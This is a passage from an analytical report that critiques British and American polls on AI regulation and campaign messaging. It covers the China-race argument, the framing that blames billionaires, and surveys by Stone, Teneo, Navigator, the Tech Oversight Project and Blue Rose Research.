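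Neither survey asked what people would give up to stay ahead of China. When pollsters do ask, more people usually choose regulation than staying ahead. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though Swartz does not say whether they formed a majority. In the firm's March 2025 survey, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Republicans may have become less supportive of regulation since then, or people may find it harder to accept losing to China than losing some competitiveness.

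This is better evidence than the Fox question, because voters who chose safety had to accept a possible downside. But the downside was hypothetical, and the wording did not specify how likely it was. A real campaign against regulation would describe a Chinese victory in more detail.

Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute also preferred safety review to helping American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", by 69% to 19%. Fewer supported international standards. After reading an objection that "adversaries like China" would continue without restrictions, 55% supported shared standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them by only 49% to 33%. That was lower than support for any of the eight domestic wordings, but the objection also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so China may not have been the main reason for the lower support.

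Concern about China can also lead people to want more control over AI companies. In the institute's survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls, as did 61% of Democrats. Many voters evidently don't share the industry's assumption that anyone who wants to beat China will want fewer rules.

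One answer to the industry is that rules should bind China too. Most of the conservative men who told Engagious they were worried about China supported a binding agreement. But in a Fox News poll of May 2026, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI, while six in ten Democrats preferred coordination with other countries.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the one older randomised test of arguments about the race with China, which dealt with military AI and predates ChatGPT. All participants were first told that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. Some then read an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China, but it did little to change their views. An article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, while a similar warning quoting Stephen Hawking had little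 effect. This is only weak evidence that the China argument fails to persuade, because the comparison group had also read about the arms race and may already have accepted the argument.

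## A British question about reining in billionaires, by party

Stone's main evidence that blaming the powerful can unite left and right comes from a forced-choice question in the UK AI Compass, the British survey that also tested the five recordings. Overall, 63.5% of adults wanted to rein in the power of billionaires, while 27.1% preferred to support businesses and engineers. More than half of both Green and Reform voters chose to rein in billionaires. Stone calls this the only frame he tested that "genuinely bridges the Green-Reform divide", and he thinks campaigners should use it because those two parties have gained most from Labour's collapse.

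The anti-billionaire answer was clearly popular, but two other answers in the same survey drew support across parties at least as well. The billionaire question also does not mention regulation.

### Two complaints about billionaires

The question had two versions. Both called for reining in the unchecked power of billionaires and wealthy corporations who use technologies like AI, but described different harms. In the "wealth" version, the billionaires "expand their fortunes at the expense of the jobs and wages of millions". In the "takeover" version, they "take over and control too many aspects of our lives and our country".

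The alternative was always to support the businesses, engineers and scientists behind innovations like AI, on the grounds that they are good for the economy and national security.

Diffusion's web summary changes the question when it reports that 63.5% want to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI". Neither version mentioned the United States or said that the billionaires were behind AI. The question's wording could also cover billionaires in other industries, such as supermarket owners, who use AI to expand their fortunes.

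### Results by party

| Party people would vote for | Chose reining in billionaires | Chose supporting business | Lead for reining in (points) | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% | +84 | 4% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | +31 | 7% |
| Reform | 55% | 34% | +21 | 11% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | −2 | 4% |

The web summary gives the same figures for the Greens, Reform and the Conservatives but puts Labour at 73%. The 62% figure is more credible because the full report gives it alongside the other two answers, and the three add up to 100%. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web edition of the full report, also gives 62% and says the table shows how people would vote tomorrow. The 73% may be an error, or it may describe people who voted Labour in 2024, some of whom have since moved to the Greens. Labour voters would be midway between Green and Reform voters at 73%, but they are much closer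 to Reform voters at 62%.

Reform voters' preference for reining in billionaires is too large to be chance. About 23% of adults intended to vote Reform, and after allowing for the survey's weighting, their answers are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 300 people. The 55% who favoured this therefore has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so it may not quite be a majority, but the 21-point lead has a margin of about 10 points.

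Among Conservatives, 47% wanted to rein in billionaires and 49% did not. The web summary nevertheless introduces the party figures as "a bipartisan view" and lists only the 47% for Conservatives.

There is also a 35-point gap between Green and Reform voters. Strong laws on AI probably divide them less. Stone's survey found 85% support for such laws, a figure he breaks down by attitude group but not by party. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, who lean Green, 94% supported the laws, compared with 90% of the Disengaged Traditionalists, who lean Reform. Those two groups were 9 to 15 points apart on billionaires, depending on the version.

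Stone could reply that attacking billionaires is just one way to argue for a policy of strong laws. But without party results for the copyright, workers and regulator recordings, readers cannot tell whether those arguments unite Green and Reform voters better.

### Wealth or takeover?

The table shows how each attitude group answered the two versions. It gives the share choosing to rein in billionaires, then the share choosing to support business. The last column gives support for strong AI laws, then support for trusting companies.

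| Group | Wealth version | Takeover version | Strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 91%, 7% | 85%, 9% | 96%, 3% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 77%, 15% | 81%, 12% | 94%, 4% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 68%, 23% | 66%, 24% | 90%, 5% |
| Uncertain Middle | 55%, 20% | 55%, 22% | 73%, 10% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 44%, 52% | 41%, 48% | 74%, 20% |
| Market Optimists | 31%, 66% | 42%, 55% | 69%, 24% |

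Stone writes that the takeover version does slightly better among the most populist groups, but in his chart the wealth version leads by 91% to 85% among the Alarmed Populists. The takeover version did better among the Pragmatic Sceptics and the Market Optimists, who are the least populist group. Either Stone's sentence is wrong or the chart's two labels are reversed, since swapping them would make the sentence true.

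The 6-point gap among the Alarmed Populists may be due to chance. Stone does not say whether different people answered the two versions of the question. If he split the sample in half, about 270 Alarmed Populists answered each version, and the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points after weighting (5.5 by the simple formula). If everyone answered both versions, the margin would be nearer 4 points and the gap would probably be real. The biggest gap in the table, 11 points among the Market Optimists, is also within its margin of about 13 points if the sample was split.

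Weighting the six groups by size gives 63% for the wealth version and 64% for the takeover version, so a campaigner has no reason here to prefer either. The results show no sign that the left responded more to a complaint about lost wages, or the right to one about losing control of the country. The Green-leaning Pragmatic Sceptics liked the takeover version slightly more, and the Reform-leaning Disengaged Traditionalists liked the wealth version slightly more.

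Stone also says both versions "dominate" the alternative. They do in four groups, but Hopeful Regulators and Market Optimists, who together make up 29% of adults, preferred supporting business in both versions.

### What the choice cannot show about AI rules

Answers to this question are a poor guide to support for regulation. The Hopeful Regulators backed strong AI laws by 74% to 20%, yet more of them chose to support businesses and engineers than to rein in billionaires. Many Market Optimists did the same. These people evidently see no conflict between admiring engineers and wanting laws that make their products safe, but they had to choose between supporting businesses and engineers and reining in billionaires.

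It is just as hard to know what the other 63.5% want. Someone who wants to rein in billionaires might have in mind a wealth tax, the break-up of large companies, a ban on political donations or safety tests for AI models, none of which the question offered. A Reform voter and a Green voter could both choose the anti-billionaire statement and still oppose each other on the bills meant to put it into practice.

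Some of the answers may have little to do with AI. Stone also asked why wealthy people in Britain had succeeded, and 62% said wealthy people had been given more opportunities while 27% said they had worked harder, almost the same split as on the billionaire question. The same people may not have given both answers, but Stone found that the attitude groups most hostile to billionaires are also the most likely to attribute wealth to opportunity. He could have tested how much mentioning AI affects the answers by asking some respondents about reining in billionaires without mentioning AI.

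A better test for campaigners would ask about a specific rule, such as giving the AI Security Institute legal power to halt an unsafe system. Half the respondents would read an attack on billionaires first and half would read a plain description of the rule. If support among Reform voters were higher after the attack, that would be good evidence for Stone's advice.

### American technology and "before China does"

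In another part of the survey, Stone did randomly assign respondents to one of three versions of a question. The first had no added ending, the second ended with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third ended with "before China does".

He describes the question in two different ways. In his chapter on digital sovereignty, respondents were asked how important it is that the UK develop its own AI capabilities. In a later chart, they were asked how important it is that the government create strong laws to regulate AI. The percentages answering "extremely important" match in every attitude group, so both descriptions almost certainly refer to the same answers.

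The version about capabilities is more likely to be right, because the endings fit it. A country can develop its own AI rather than rely on America's, but it makes little sense to pass laws rather than rely on American technology. If that version is right, the test doesn't measure support for AI laws, since someone could want a British AI industry and also want it to face very few rules.

With no ending, 53% called the goal very or extremely important. The share was 63% with the ending about the United States and 55% with the one about China. After weighting, the margin of error on each difference is about 6.5 points. The ending about the United States therefore had a real effect, and a larger one than the ending about China, whose 2-point gain could be chance.

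The table shows the same measure by current voting intention.

| Voting intention | No ending | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 37% | 57% | 34% |
| Labour | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| Reform | 53% | 57% | 69% |
| Conservative | 56% | 69% | 63% |

With the American ending, the figure was 57% among both Green and Reform voters. This is the other result that undermines the claim that only the attack on billionaires closes the gap between the two parties' voters. But the ending raised the Green figure by 20 points and the Reform figure by only 4, which is well within the margin of error. Reform voters responded much more to the mention of China.

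Stone also claims that mentioning the wrong country "backfires". In his best example, the Chinese ending lowered the figure by 8 points among people who voted Green in 2024. Those voters were only 6% of the sample, or about 55 people for each ending, and the margin of error on that difference is at least 18 points. The evidence shows that the Chinese ending did not noticeably help with Green voters, but it does not show that the ending put them off.

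His advice to talk about dependence on America rather than competition with China is reasonable if the aim is to make the British public value home-grown AI. He also treats the result as support for naming American billionaires as the villain, but the American ending did not accuse anyone. People may dislike depending on another country's technology even if its companies behave well.

### The American label and Elon Musk

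In the same survey, calling AI companies American made them less popular. 30% of people had a favourable view of "AI technology companies", compared with 25% for "US AI technology companies". The net scores (favourable minus unfavourable) were −24 and −33. Both labels came with the same four examples (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google), so the difference comes from the label, not from which firms people had in mind.

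Stone calls this an A/B comparison, which usually means different people see different versions, but elsewhere he says people rated the two labels alongside each other. If so, the repeated question may have drawn their attention to the word "US" and suggested that they should rate American firms lower.

The penalty varied a lot between groups. The net score fell from +38 to +6 among the Hopeful Regulators and from −49 to −68 among the Pragmatic Sceptics. It fell by only 3 points among the Alarmed Populists, who already had a very low opinion of AI companies. The Uncertain Middle were 6 points less negative about the American companies, although Stone says that sentiment drops notably in every group. The label therefore lowered scores most among heavy AI users, and there is little sign that it especially appeals to Reform-leaning groups.

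Musk is harder to use as a villain that both parties dislike. He was viewed favourably by 44% of Reform voters, 3% of Green voters and 19% of the public. (Stone's chart labels these as net scores, but they must be favourable shares, because Musk's net score with the public was −53.) Stone describes him as a marker of political identity and warns that audiences will judge campaigners by whether they appear to be for or against him.

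This complicates Stone's advice to name specific actors. The billionaire question let respondents imagine any billionaire they disliked, so a Green voter could think of Musk while a Reform voter thought of somebody else. A campaign that named Musk would please the Greens but might lose many of the Reform voters it was trying to win. Naming a less familiar executive might avoid that, but many listeners would not know who it was.

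### Teneo's test of arguments for AI

The billionaire question would be harder to win against a better alternative, and a commercial test published in May 2026 suggests what that alternative might be. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the polling company FocalData randomly assigned 2,004 British adults to six groups of 326 to 343 people. Five groups each read a different argument for AI, about 130 words long, and the sixth read none. FocalData then asked everyone whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

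Teneo has an obvious commercial interest, since it advises chief executives and presents the report as a guide for a technology industry trying to win over the public and politicians. In the foreword, Teneo says it helps companies "make the arguments that change minds". Teneo also stresses how badly technology professionals predicted the results, which gives companies a good reason to hire a firm that runs tests. It has an AI partnership with the market-research company Evidenza.

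| Argument | Support more use of AI | Found it believable | Found it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | not asked | not asked |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | 56% | 42% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | 57% | 47% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% | 63% | 60% |

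The public services argument raised support by 11 points, against a margin of error of about 7.6. Even after accounting for the five arguments Teneo tested, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. When Teneo asked people what they liked about the text, they talked mainly about the NHS, especially shorter waits and less paperwork for staff. Teneo's press release, *How Improving the NHS and Public Services Can Transform the UK's Views*, calls this a move from "referendum-losing" to "referendum-winning" support, which is a bold way to describe answers people gave right after reading one side of the case.

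The test does not support Teneo's claim that only the public services argument really changed minds. The everyday life argument raised support by 7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the 4-point difference between the two arguments is well within the margin of error.

The reassurance argument, with its promise of "clear rules and strong safeguards", shows that ratings can mislead. Although 63% found it believable, almost as many as believed the public services argument, its readers supported AI exactly as much as people who had read nothing. Stone's scores for his recordings are also ratings, so they could mislead in the same way.

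Teneo found higher support after the public services argument among people who had voted Labour (67%, against 53% in the control group), Reform (53% against 40%) and Conservative (52% against 47%). It warns that these samples are small. With 50 Reform voters in each group, for instance, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points. Teneo gives no figure for Green voters, so its result doesn't show whether the argument bridges the divide that interests Stone.

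The result suggests that Stone's question set reining in billionaires against a weak alternative, which praised engineers for helping the economy and national security. Teneo's two economic arguments were among the least effective, raising support by 3 points and 1 point, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The choice might have been much closer if the alternative had been supporting engineers who cut NHS waiting times.

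Teneo also asked people to choose the most important drawback of AI from a list of six. The most common choice, at 24%, was that AI is developing faster than the rules and may do irreversible harm in unpredictable ways. Fraud and abuse came next at 22%, followed by lost jobs at 15% and damage to the creative industries at 13%. In Stone's test, by contrast, the copyright recording beat the warning about runaway AI.

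Blame may partly explain the difference. Teneo's item on the creative industries complained that AI was flooding the world with "slop" but accused no company, while Stone's recording accused American firms of robbery. But Teneo's respondents were choosing the most important drawback, not rating a speech, and five in six had just read an argument in favour of AI. Teneo did not test an attack on AI companies, so its results cannot show whether blame made the difference.

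People who support using more AI may also support strict rules. A patient may want a faster diagnosis and still want an inspector to check the software. Teneo's text described what AI could do for nurses and patients but did not mention who would supply it, which is a more difficult subject. When Stone asked about sharing anonymised health records with researchers and companies to develop treatments, 41% were in favour, but 48% thought private companies should not have the records at all. A campaigner could answer the promise of shorter waits by asking which companies would get the data, but neither survey tested that reply.

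## Navigator's test of the "corrupt elite" message in US swing districts

In the summer of 2026, Navigator Research asked voters in competitive US congressional districts whether the heads of technology companies are a corrupt elite or successful entrepreneurs. Voters chose "corrupt elite" by 65% to 22%, as Boudreau (2026) reported on 30 July in *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground*. The question was similar to Stone's, which asked the British about reining in billionaires, but it made a harsher accusation against a narrower target. When Navigator instead accused Donald Trump and congressional Republicans of taking the industry's money, only 54% said this concerned them.

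### The sponsor and the sample

Navigator runs polls and advises people on what to say. Its lead pollsters come from Global Strategy Group, GBAO and Impact Research, three firms that work for Democrats. According to Navigator Research's *Our Mission*, it offers strategists, advocates and elected officials "winning policy arguments". In July 2024 it was more open about which side it supported, telling progressives on the home page that carried Navigator Research's *Two in Three Americans Say They Will Watch the Olympics* (2024) that they had "the right policy prescriptions, but not always the right framing".

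Impact Research surveyed 1,500 likely voters in 67 House districts between 23 June and 1 July 2026. The firm texted people a link to an online questionnaire and checked respondents against a voter file (Hamberg, 2026, *High Costs Raise Worries in the Battleground*). The stated margin of error is ±2.5 points, which does not account for any weighting. Hamberg also reports a separate result for districts that Trump won by at least 10.5 points, so not all of the 67 were close in 2024.

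### Dislike of the companies

AI companies had a 65% unfavourable rating, close to the 66% for "Big Tech" and lower than the 76% for social media companies. Favourable ratings were 23% for AI companies and 17% for social media companies. (Boudreau gives a net score of −65 for social media companies, but 17 minus 76 is −59.) Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 35% of voters viewed AI companies very unfavourably.

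Marquette University, a pollster with no obvious stake in the matter, reported a similar result in 2026. Congress, AI companies and Facebook received the lowest confidence ratings in its national poll.

People seem to dislike AI itself much less. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 42% viewed it favourably and 51% unfavourably in Navigator's national survey for September 2026. By early October the two sides were level, at 46% and 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). The national samples aren't strictly comparable with likely voters in 67 districts, but the difference is large and should encourage anyone who wants to campaign against the companies instead of the technology. But Navigator also described Americans in October as "mixed" in their views of leading AI companies, so the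 phrase "AI companies" may be less popular than the actual firms.

People who dislike the companies can favor different remedies. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology firms, used a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults to argue that the public wants "competition, not consolidation". More competition might reduce the power of the largest firms, but it would also put more companies in the race to build advanced AI.

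### Corrupt elite or successful entrepreneurs

In Navigator's hostile statement, the heads of Big Tech, social media and AI companies belong to a corrupt elite that profits from "harmful, addictive products" and uses the money to manipulate politics and enrich itself at everyone else's expense. In the friendly statement, they are successful entrepreneurs who have built products people want, created jobs and growth, and driven innovation. Most of the claims in one statement do not contradict those in the other. An executive could build something popular, employ thousands of people and use the profits to buy political favours. Voters who believe all of that have to choose the description they think matters more, or the one that better suits their mood.

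The 65% to 22% split is almost identical to the 65% to 23% split in opinions of AI companies, which suggests that people's feelings about the companies strongly influenced their answers. If largely the same people made up both 65% groups, the question mostly measured their dislike of the companies a second time, and the accusation of corruption added little.

The claim about manipulating politics has some support of its own. In the same survey, 67% said technology companies have a lot of influence over decisions in Washington. But voters don't see the industry as uniquely powerful. When Navigator asked people in an April 2026 national survey to pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics, 40% picked oil and gas and 34% picked tech and AI companies.

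Navigator says the hostility crosses party lines. Republicans dislike social media companies as much as everyone else does (77% unfavourable), and they view AI companies and Big Tech more negatively than positively. A majority of independents dislike each of the three, although 21% could not rate AI companies. These ratings only partly show how each party sees the "corrupt elite" charge, because a Republican can dislike Facebook, perhaps for how it moderates posts, without believing its boss is corrupt.

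Support for action is even broader. On a question worded without accusing anyone, 86% overall said it was important for the next Congress to strengthen safety standards for Big Tech, social media and AI companies, including more than three-quarters of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

### Three kinds of executive in one statement

The hostile statement covers social media executives as well as AI executives, so the 65% does not measure how many voters think the heads of AI companies are corrupt. The word "addictive" fits a social media feed better than most AI products, and it was also in the news. The Tech Oversight Project, an American group that campaigns for antitrust laws against the largest technology firms, published a poll on addictive design hours before Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was due to testify in a trial about it (*Survey Shows Near-Universal Support for Holding Google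 and Meta Accountable*). Voters who had those trials in mind were judging Meta and Google for something other than AI, though both companies build it.

Social media bosses are also much better known. In Navigator's October survey, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei, while 92% had an opinion of Elon Musk and 80% had one of Zuckerberg. (Verasight found far fewer people unfamiliar with Altman in April, so the figure depends on how the pollster asks.) Many voters must have pictured Zuckerberg or Musk when they read the statement. Musk runs both a social media company and an AI company, so voters who pictured him might not have been able to say which kind of executive they had in mind.

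The merged wording probably raised agreement, but perhaps not because people like AI executives more than other tech executives. Among people with an opinion, 63% dislike Altman and 67% dislike Amodei, compared with 66% for Zuckerberg and 61% for Musk. The comparison is rough because the few people who know who Amodei is aren't typical. It still suggests that a question about AI executives alone would have produced more "don't know" answers, but not necessarily more agreement that they are successful entrepreneurs.

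The distinction soon disappeared from accounts of the survey. In its August summary, Navigator wrote that 65% agreed that "AI CEOs" are part of a corrupt elite. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026), an article in the newsletter Liberty & Power, then reported that the same 65% held this view of "AI executives". A campaigner who read either account would think Navigator had tested an accusation against the AI industry.

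### Which charges alarmed voters most

Navigator also asked voters how concerning they found a series of statements about technology companies. At least 60% called each one "very concerning". Statements about harm to children and rising costs ranked highest, and the biggest individual concerns were AI chatbots, scams on social media and the use of AI to deny patients' claims. A message about AI causing job losses ranked last, though Boudreau calls it "still successful".

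Voters may therefore be ready to believe serious accusations against technology executives in general, but the charges that alarm them most describe a specific harm to a child, a patient or a household budget. This fits Stone's advice to include a concrete harm, but gives less support to his advice to name a villain, because the villain is often not an AI company. An insurer denies the patient's claim, and a criminal runs the scam, even if a social media company lets it spread. Only the charge about chatbots is aimed directly at the companies that build AI.

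Being concrete isn't enough either, since losing a job is as concrete as paying a higher bill. The low rank of jobs is surprising because messages about jobs came first when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to pick the most compelling reasons to act. Disbelief doesn't seem to explain the low rank, since 69% of registered voters in Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities, more than the 63% who agreed that it will expose young people to harmful content. People may think job losses are likely but be more upset by other outcomes. They may also expect AI to take somebody else's job.

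All the statements scored at least 60% on "very concerning", so even the lowest-ranked one scored high. Like Stone's ratings, these scores don't show whether a charge makes anyone more likely to support a new law.

Navigator's question about data centres suggests that a specific accusation can do about as well as a sweeping one. The hostile statement said that data centres make big promises to get into communities and then employ very few people. It cited an analysis that found one permanent job in Virginia for every $54 million invested. Although it didn't mention corruption, voters preferred it to a contrasting statement by 62% to 22%, close to the result for the "corrupt elite" statement. But many voters outside the Democratic Party were undecided about data centres, with 27% of Republicans and 28% of independents saying they didn't know.

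Warnings about the technology can also do well in surveys like these, and people can share those fears without thinking badly of any AI company. In Navigator's October national survey, 75% of respondents were concerned about bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, and Navigator listed autonomous AI among people's greatest worries.

### Adding Trump and the Republicans

The July survey included one charge against politicians. It accused Trump and congressional Republicans of accepting millions from the technology industry, including AI companies, and then backing attempts to scrap AI laws and other online protections. 54% said this raised concerns, and 43% called them "very serious". For every charge against the companies, at least 60% chose the similar answer "very concerning", so the charge against politicians scored at least 17 points lower.

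Some of that gap would probably exist even without Trump's name. Political donations are a duller subject than a chatbot that harms a child, and the two answers are worded differently. Voters may also have doubted that the politicians took the money or were influenced by it.

Even so, 54% looks a lot like ordinary opposition to the president. In the same survey, 57% disapproved of his handling of the economy. In August, 60% of Americans said he was bringing more corruption to Washington than he was fixing, according to Navigator Research's *No Matter How They Define It, Majority of Americans Agree* (2026). In October, 52% disapproved of his handling of AI. If people were mainly reacting to his name, the result reflects their existing opposition to him and is weak evidence of how they saw the companies.

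Whether this is a failure depends on what the message is for. A Democratic candidate in a close district might be satisfied with an attack that concerns 54% of voters. A campaigner who needs Republican votes in Congress to pass an AI law has more to lose by turning a complaint about companies into a complaint about one party.

### The Tech Oversight Project's questions

The Tech Oversight Project asked about tech influence with and without mentioning Trump. Morning Consult put the project's questions to 1,800 registered voters between 17 and 19 December 2025, with a margin of error of ±2 points. The table shows three of the questions.

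| Question | Critical answer | Other answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tech companies have too much influence in Washington? | Yes: 61% | No: 19% | 20% |
| Is the Trump administration too close to Big Tech? | Too close, and often puts the companies first: 54% | Not too close, and does what is best for the country: 26% | 20% |
| What do events like Trump's White House dinner for technology leaders do? | Allow undue influence: 42% | Let policymakers hear industry's concerns: 35% | 22% |

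Adding the Trump administration reduced agreement by 7 points and increased disagreement by 7 points. The change is too large to be chance, but the question format also changed. The influence question was a simple yes or no, while the administration question included an alternative that Trump's supporters would find attractive. The dinner question included a reasonable defence of meeting business leaders, and the critical answer's lead fell to 7 points. Voters evidently find an accusation of improper influence much weaker when they also hear an innocent explanation.

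These totals are very weak evidence of whether Trump's own voters accepted the charge against him. The sample included 811 people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 795 who had voted for Trump and 194 who had chosen someone else or not voted. The 54% who thought the administration was too close to Big Tech came to 964 people, and it is possible that none of them had voted for Trump. At least 89 Trump voters must have agreed that tech companies have too much influence, and the true number is probably much higher.

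Voters responded similarly to the other questions. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policy, 49% chose Big Tech and only 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. Thirty-six percent trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% had little or no trust in it. But a question about state AI laws did slightly better than the direct accusation. After reading that Trump had signed an order restricting these laws, voters said by 57% to 24% that states should be able to pass them.

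Republicans can be more receptive when the target is only the industry. An earlier poll from the Tech Oversight Project (2025) found that 60% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats supported taxing Big Tech to offset the associated costs. The group also says that 54% of Trump voters "see through" technology executives' efforts to please the administration. The phrase is the sponsor's, but the finding suggests that criticism of the same relationship might offend fewer Republicans if it accused the executives of flattering the president instead of accusing the president of selling favours.

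Even Democrats have not always agreed with the more partisan charge. In February 2025, a Tech Oversight Project press release (2025) cited a Navigator finding that 50% of Democrats and 33% of independents agreed that Trump's policies were deeply corrupt and put him in the pockets of billionaire chief executives. Trump was then less than a month into his second term, and more people may agree now.

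### Could Democrats claim the message?

Some Democrats want their party to lead the attack on the industry. All five Democratic pollsters and strategists Winsor interviewed thought the party should be more aggressive, including Alyssa Cass of Slingshot, who had advised Alex Bores. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative called public trust on AI "a true jump ball" between the parties. Winsor cites Navigator's finding that 62% of swing voters in the battleground districts trusted neither party to manage the impact of Big Tech, social media and AI. Nationally in October, 32% trusted the Democrats on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure.

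The strategists think whichever party takes up the issue could win these voters. But many of them may doubt that any politician would stand up to the companies, in which case a more aggressive speech from a Democrat might not persuade them. Democrats also struggle to present themselves as champions of ordinary people. Navigator Research's *State of the Battleground*, a February 2026 survey of 62 competitive districts, found that 55% thought congressional Democrats were more focused on helping "other people" than "people like me". Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that by October, candidates from both parties, not only Democrats, were attacking data centres and the AI industry's influence.

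The electoral benefit may also be modest. In September, 60% named inflation and the cost of living as a priority for the president and Congress, while only 16% named AI, up from 7% in December 2025.

A partisan campaign could also push Republicans towards defending the industry. Their net opinion of AI rose from −1 in September to +15 in October, a few weeks after Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error for that change is about 13 points, so the rise is probably real. Trump's example can explain only part of the rise, because opinion also improved by 10 points among all Americans, and 59% had heard little or nothing about what he had done.

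## Blue Rose Research and the dispute over a campaign pollster's findings

Blue Rose Research is a polling and analytics firm that works for Democratic campaigns and progressive groups. Shenker-Osorio had results like this firm's in mind when she complained about Pollingism. In March 2026, the firm produced two slide decks about AI whose findings on corporate framing seem to conflict. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that populist videos about AI increase support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, two attacks on Big Tech scored well below average.

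### A rigged country and the profits from AI

The affordability deck starts with a December 2025 survey about the economy, in which the firm asked 6,265 people to choose between two descriptions of America. 64% said it is rigged for the elite, with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules, while 26% said things are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead. The firm asked its questions about AI in separate surveys in January and March 2026.

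The table gives the share who chose each statement, then the share who chose the alternative or disagreed.

| Statement | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 64%, 26% | 88%, 6% | 67%, 23% | 41%, 47% |
| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 55%, 24% | 64%, 18% | 55%, 24% | 46%, 30% |
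| Government should help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits | 58%, 20% | 67%, 15% | 56%, 23% | 50%, 24% |
| A tax on the companies that profit most from AI should pay for such help, rather than a tax on large fortunes | 49%, 27% | 47%, 33% | 48%, 26% | 50%, 20% |
| A small group of private tech companies should not be left alone to decide about AI | 69%, 17% | 72%, 17% | 65%, 21% | 68%, 16% |

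The general populist statement divides the parties far more than the specific ones do. Harris and Trump voters are 47 points apart on whether America is rigged, but only 18 points apart on limiting AI profits and 4 points apart on leaving decisions to the companies. More Trump voters call the country fair than rigged, perhaps because Trump was president, but they still prefer limits on AI profits by 46% to 30%. A campaigner trying to reach Republicans might therefore do better to criticize AI companies without also calling the whole system corrupt.

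The tax question separates two targets that populist messages usually combine, companies and the rich. Trump voters preferred taxing AI companies to taxing people with more than $50 million by 50% to 20%, while Harris voters were more evenly split. Respondents couldn't reject both taxes, but the result suggests that, for voters on the right, companies make a better target than rich individuals.

Some of these percentages deserve less weight than others. The statement about profits combines a limit on earnings with a duty to pay for lost jobs, and a respondent might support only one of them. The 69% comes from an agree-disagree question, and it is probably too high because people tend to agree with statements they are shown.

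Only 27% of respondents trusted tech companies "a lot" or "some" to do the right thing in developing AI. Yet in December 2025, 78% had a favourable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon, both of which build AI. OpenAI was viewed favourably by 29% and unfavourably by 36%, and 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to say. Blue Rose Research concludes that Americans have concerns about AI companies in particular, but much of what it found is unfamiliarity with those companies. Among Navigator's swing-district voters, 66% had an unfavourable opinion of "Big Tech". The label seems to be much less popular than some of the companies it covers, so a message that attacks Google by name could do worse than one that attacks Big Tech.

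### An issue in 29th place

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. The firm used the same best-and-worst method that Trippenbach and colleagues used to rank AI fears, so the result shows how AI compares with other issues, not how many people care about it.

Journalists drew opposite lessons from that ranking. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasized that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cited 29th place as a sign that AI was not yet on voters' minds at election time. Both accounts are accurate. For a campaigner, the low rank means that a voter may sincerely want to limit AI profits and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

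The deck also shows that people worry about AI even when a question doesn't blame companies. In March 2026, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while 52% were concerned about such a loss when the question gave no cause. Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so the first figure should be no higher than the second. Mentioning AI seems to have made people slightly more worried.

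Most people (67%) also did not trust leaders in government and the technology industry when they say AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% did. Because the question grouped the two kinds of leader together, the result can't show whether people distrusted government leaders, industry leaders or both.

### How the firm scores a message

The firm measures persuasion with randomised tests inside online surveys, not with those opinion questions. The treatment effect in these tests is a change in support for Democrats.

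The firm then ranks the effect against those of earlier messages. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) says that messages with higher percentiles are better at "moving a voter to support a Democrat", and recommends using anything above the 50th. The comparison group and even the outcome can change from one project to another. DCCC and DSCC's *Republicans' Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), a memo by the Democrats' two congressional campaign committees, scored messages by how much they increased disapproval of Trump and congressional Republicans, and ranked them against about 250 others, so a 90th-percentile score there does not mean the same thing as one in the gas-price memo.

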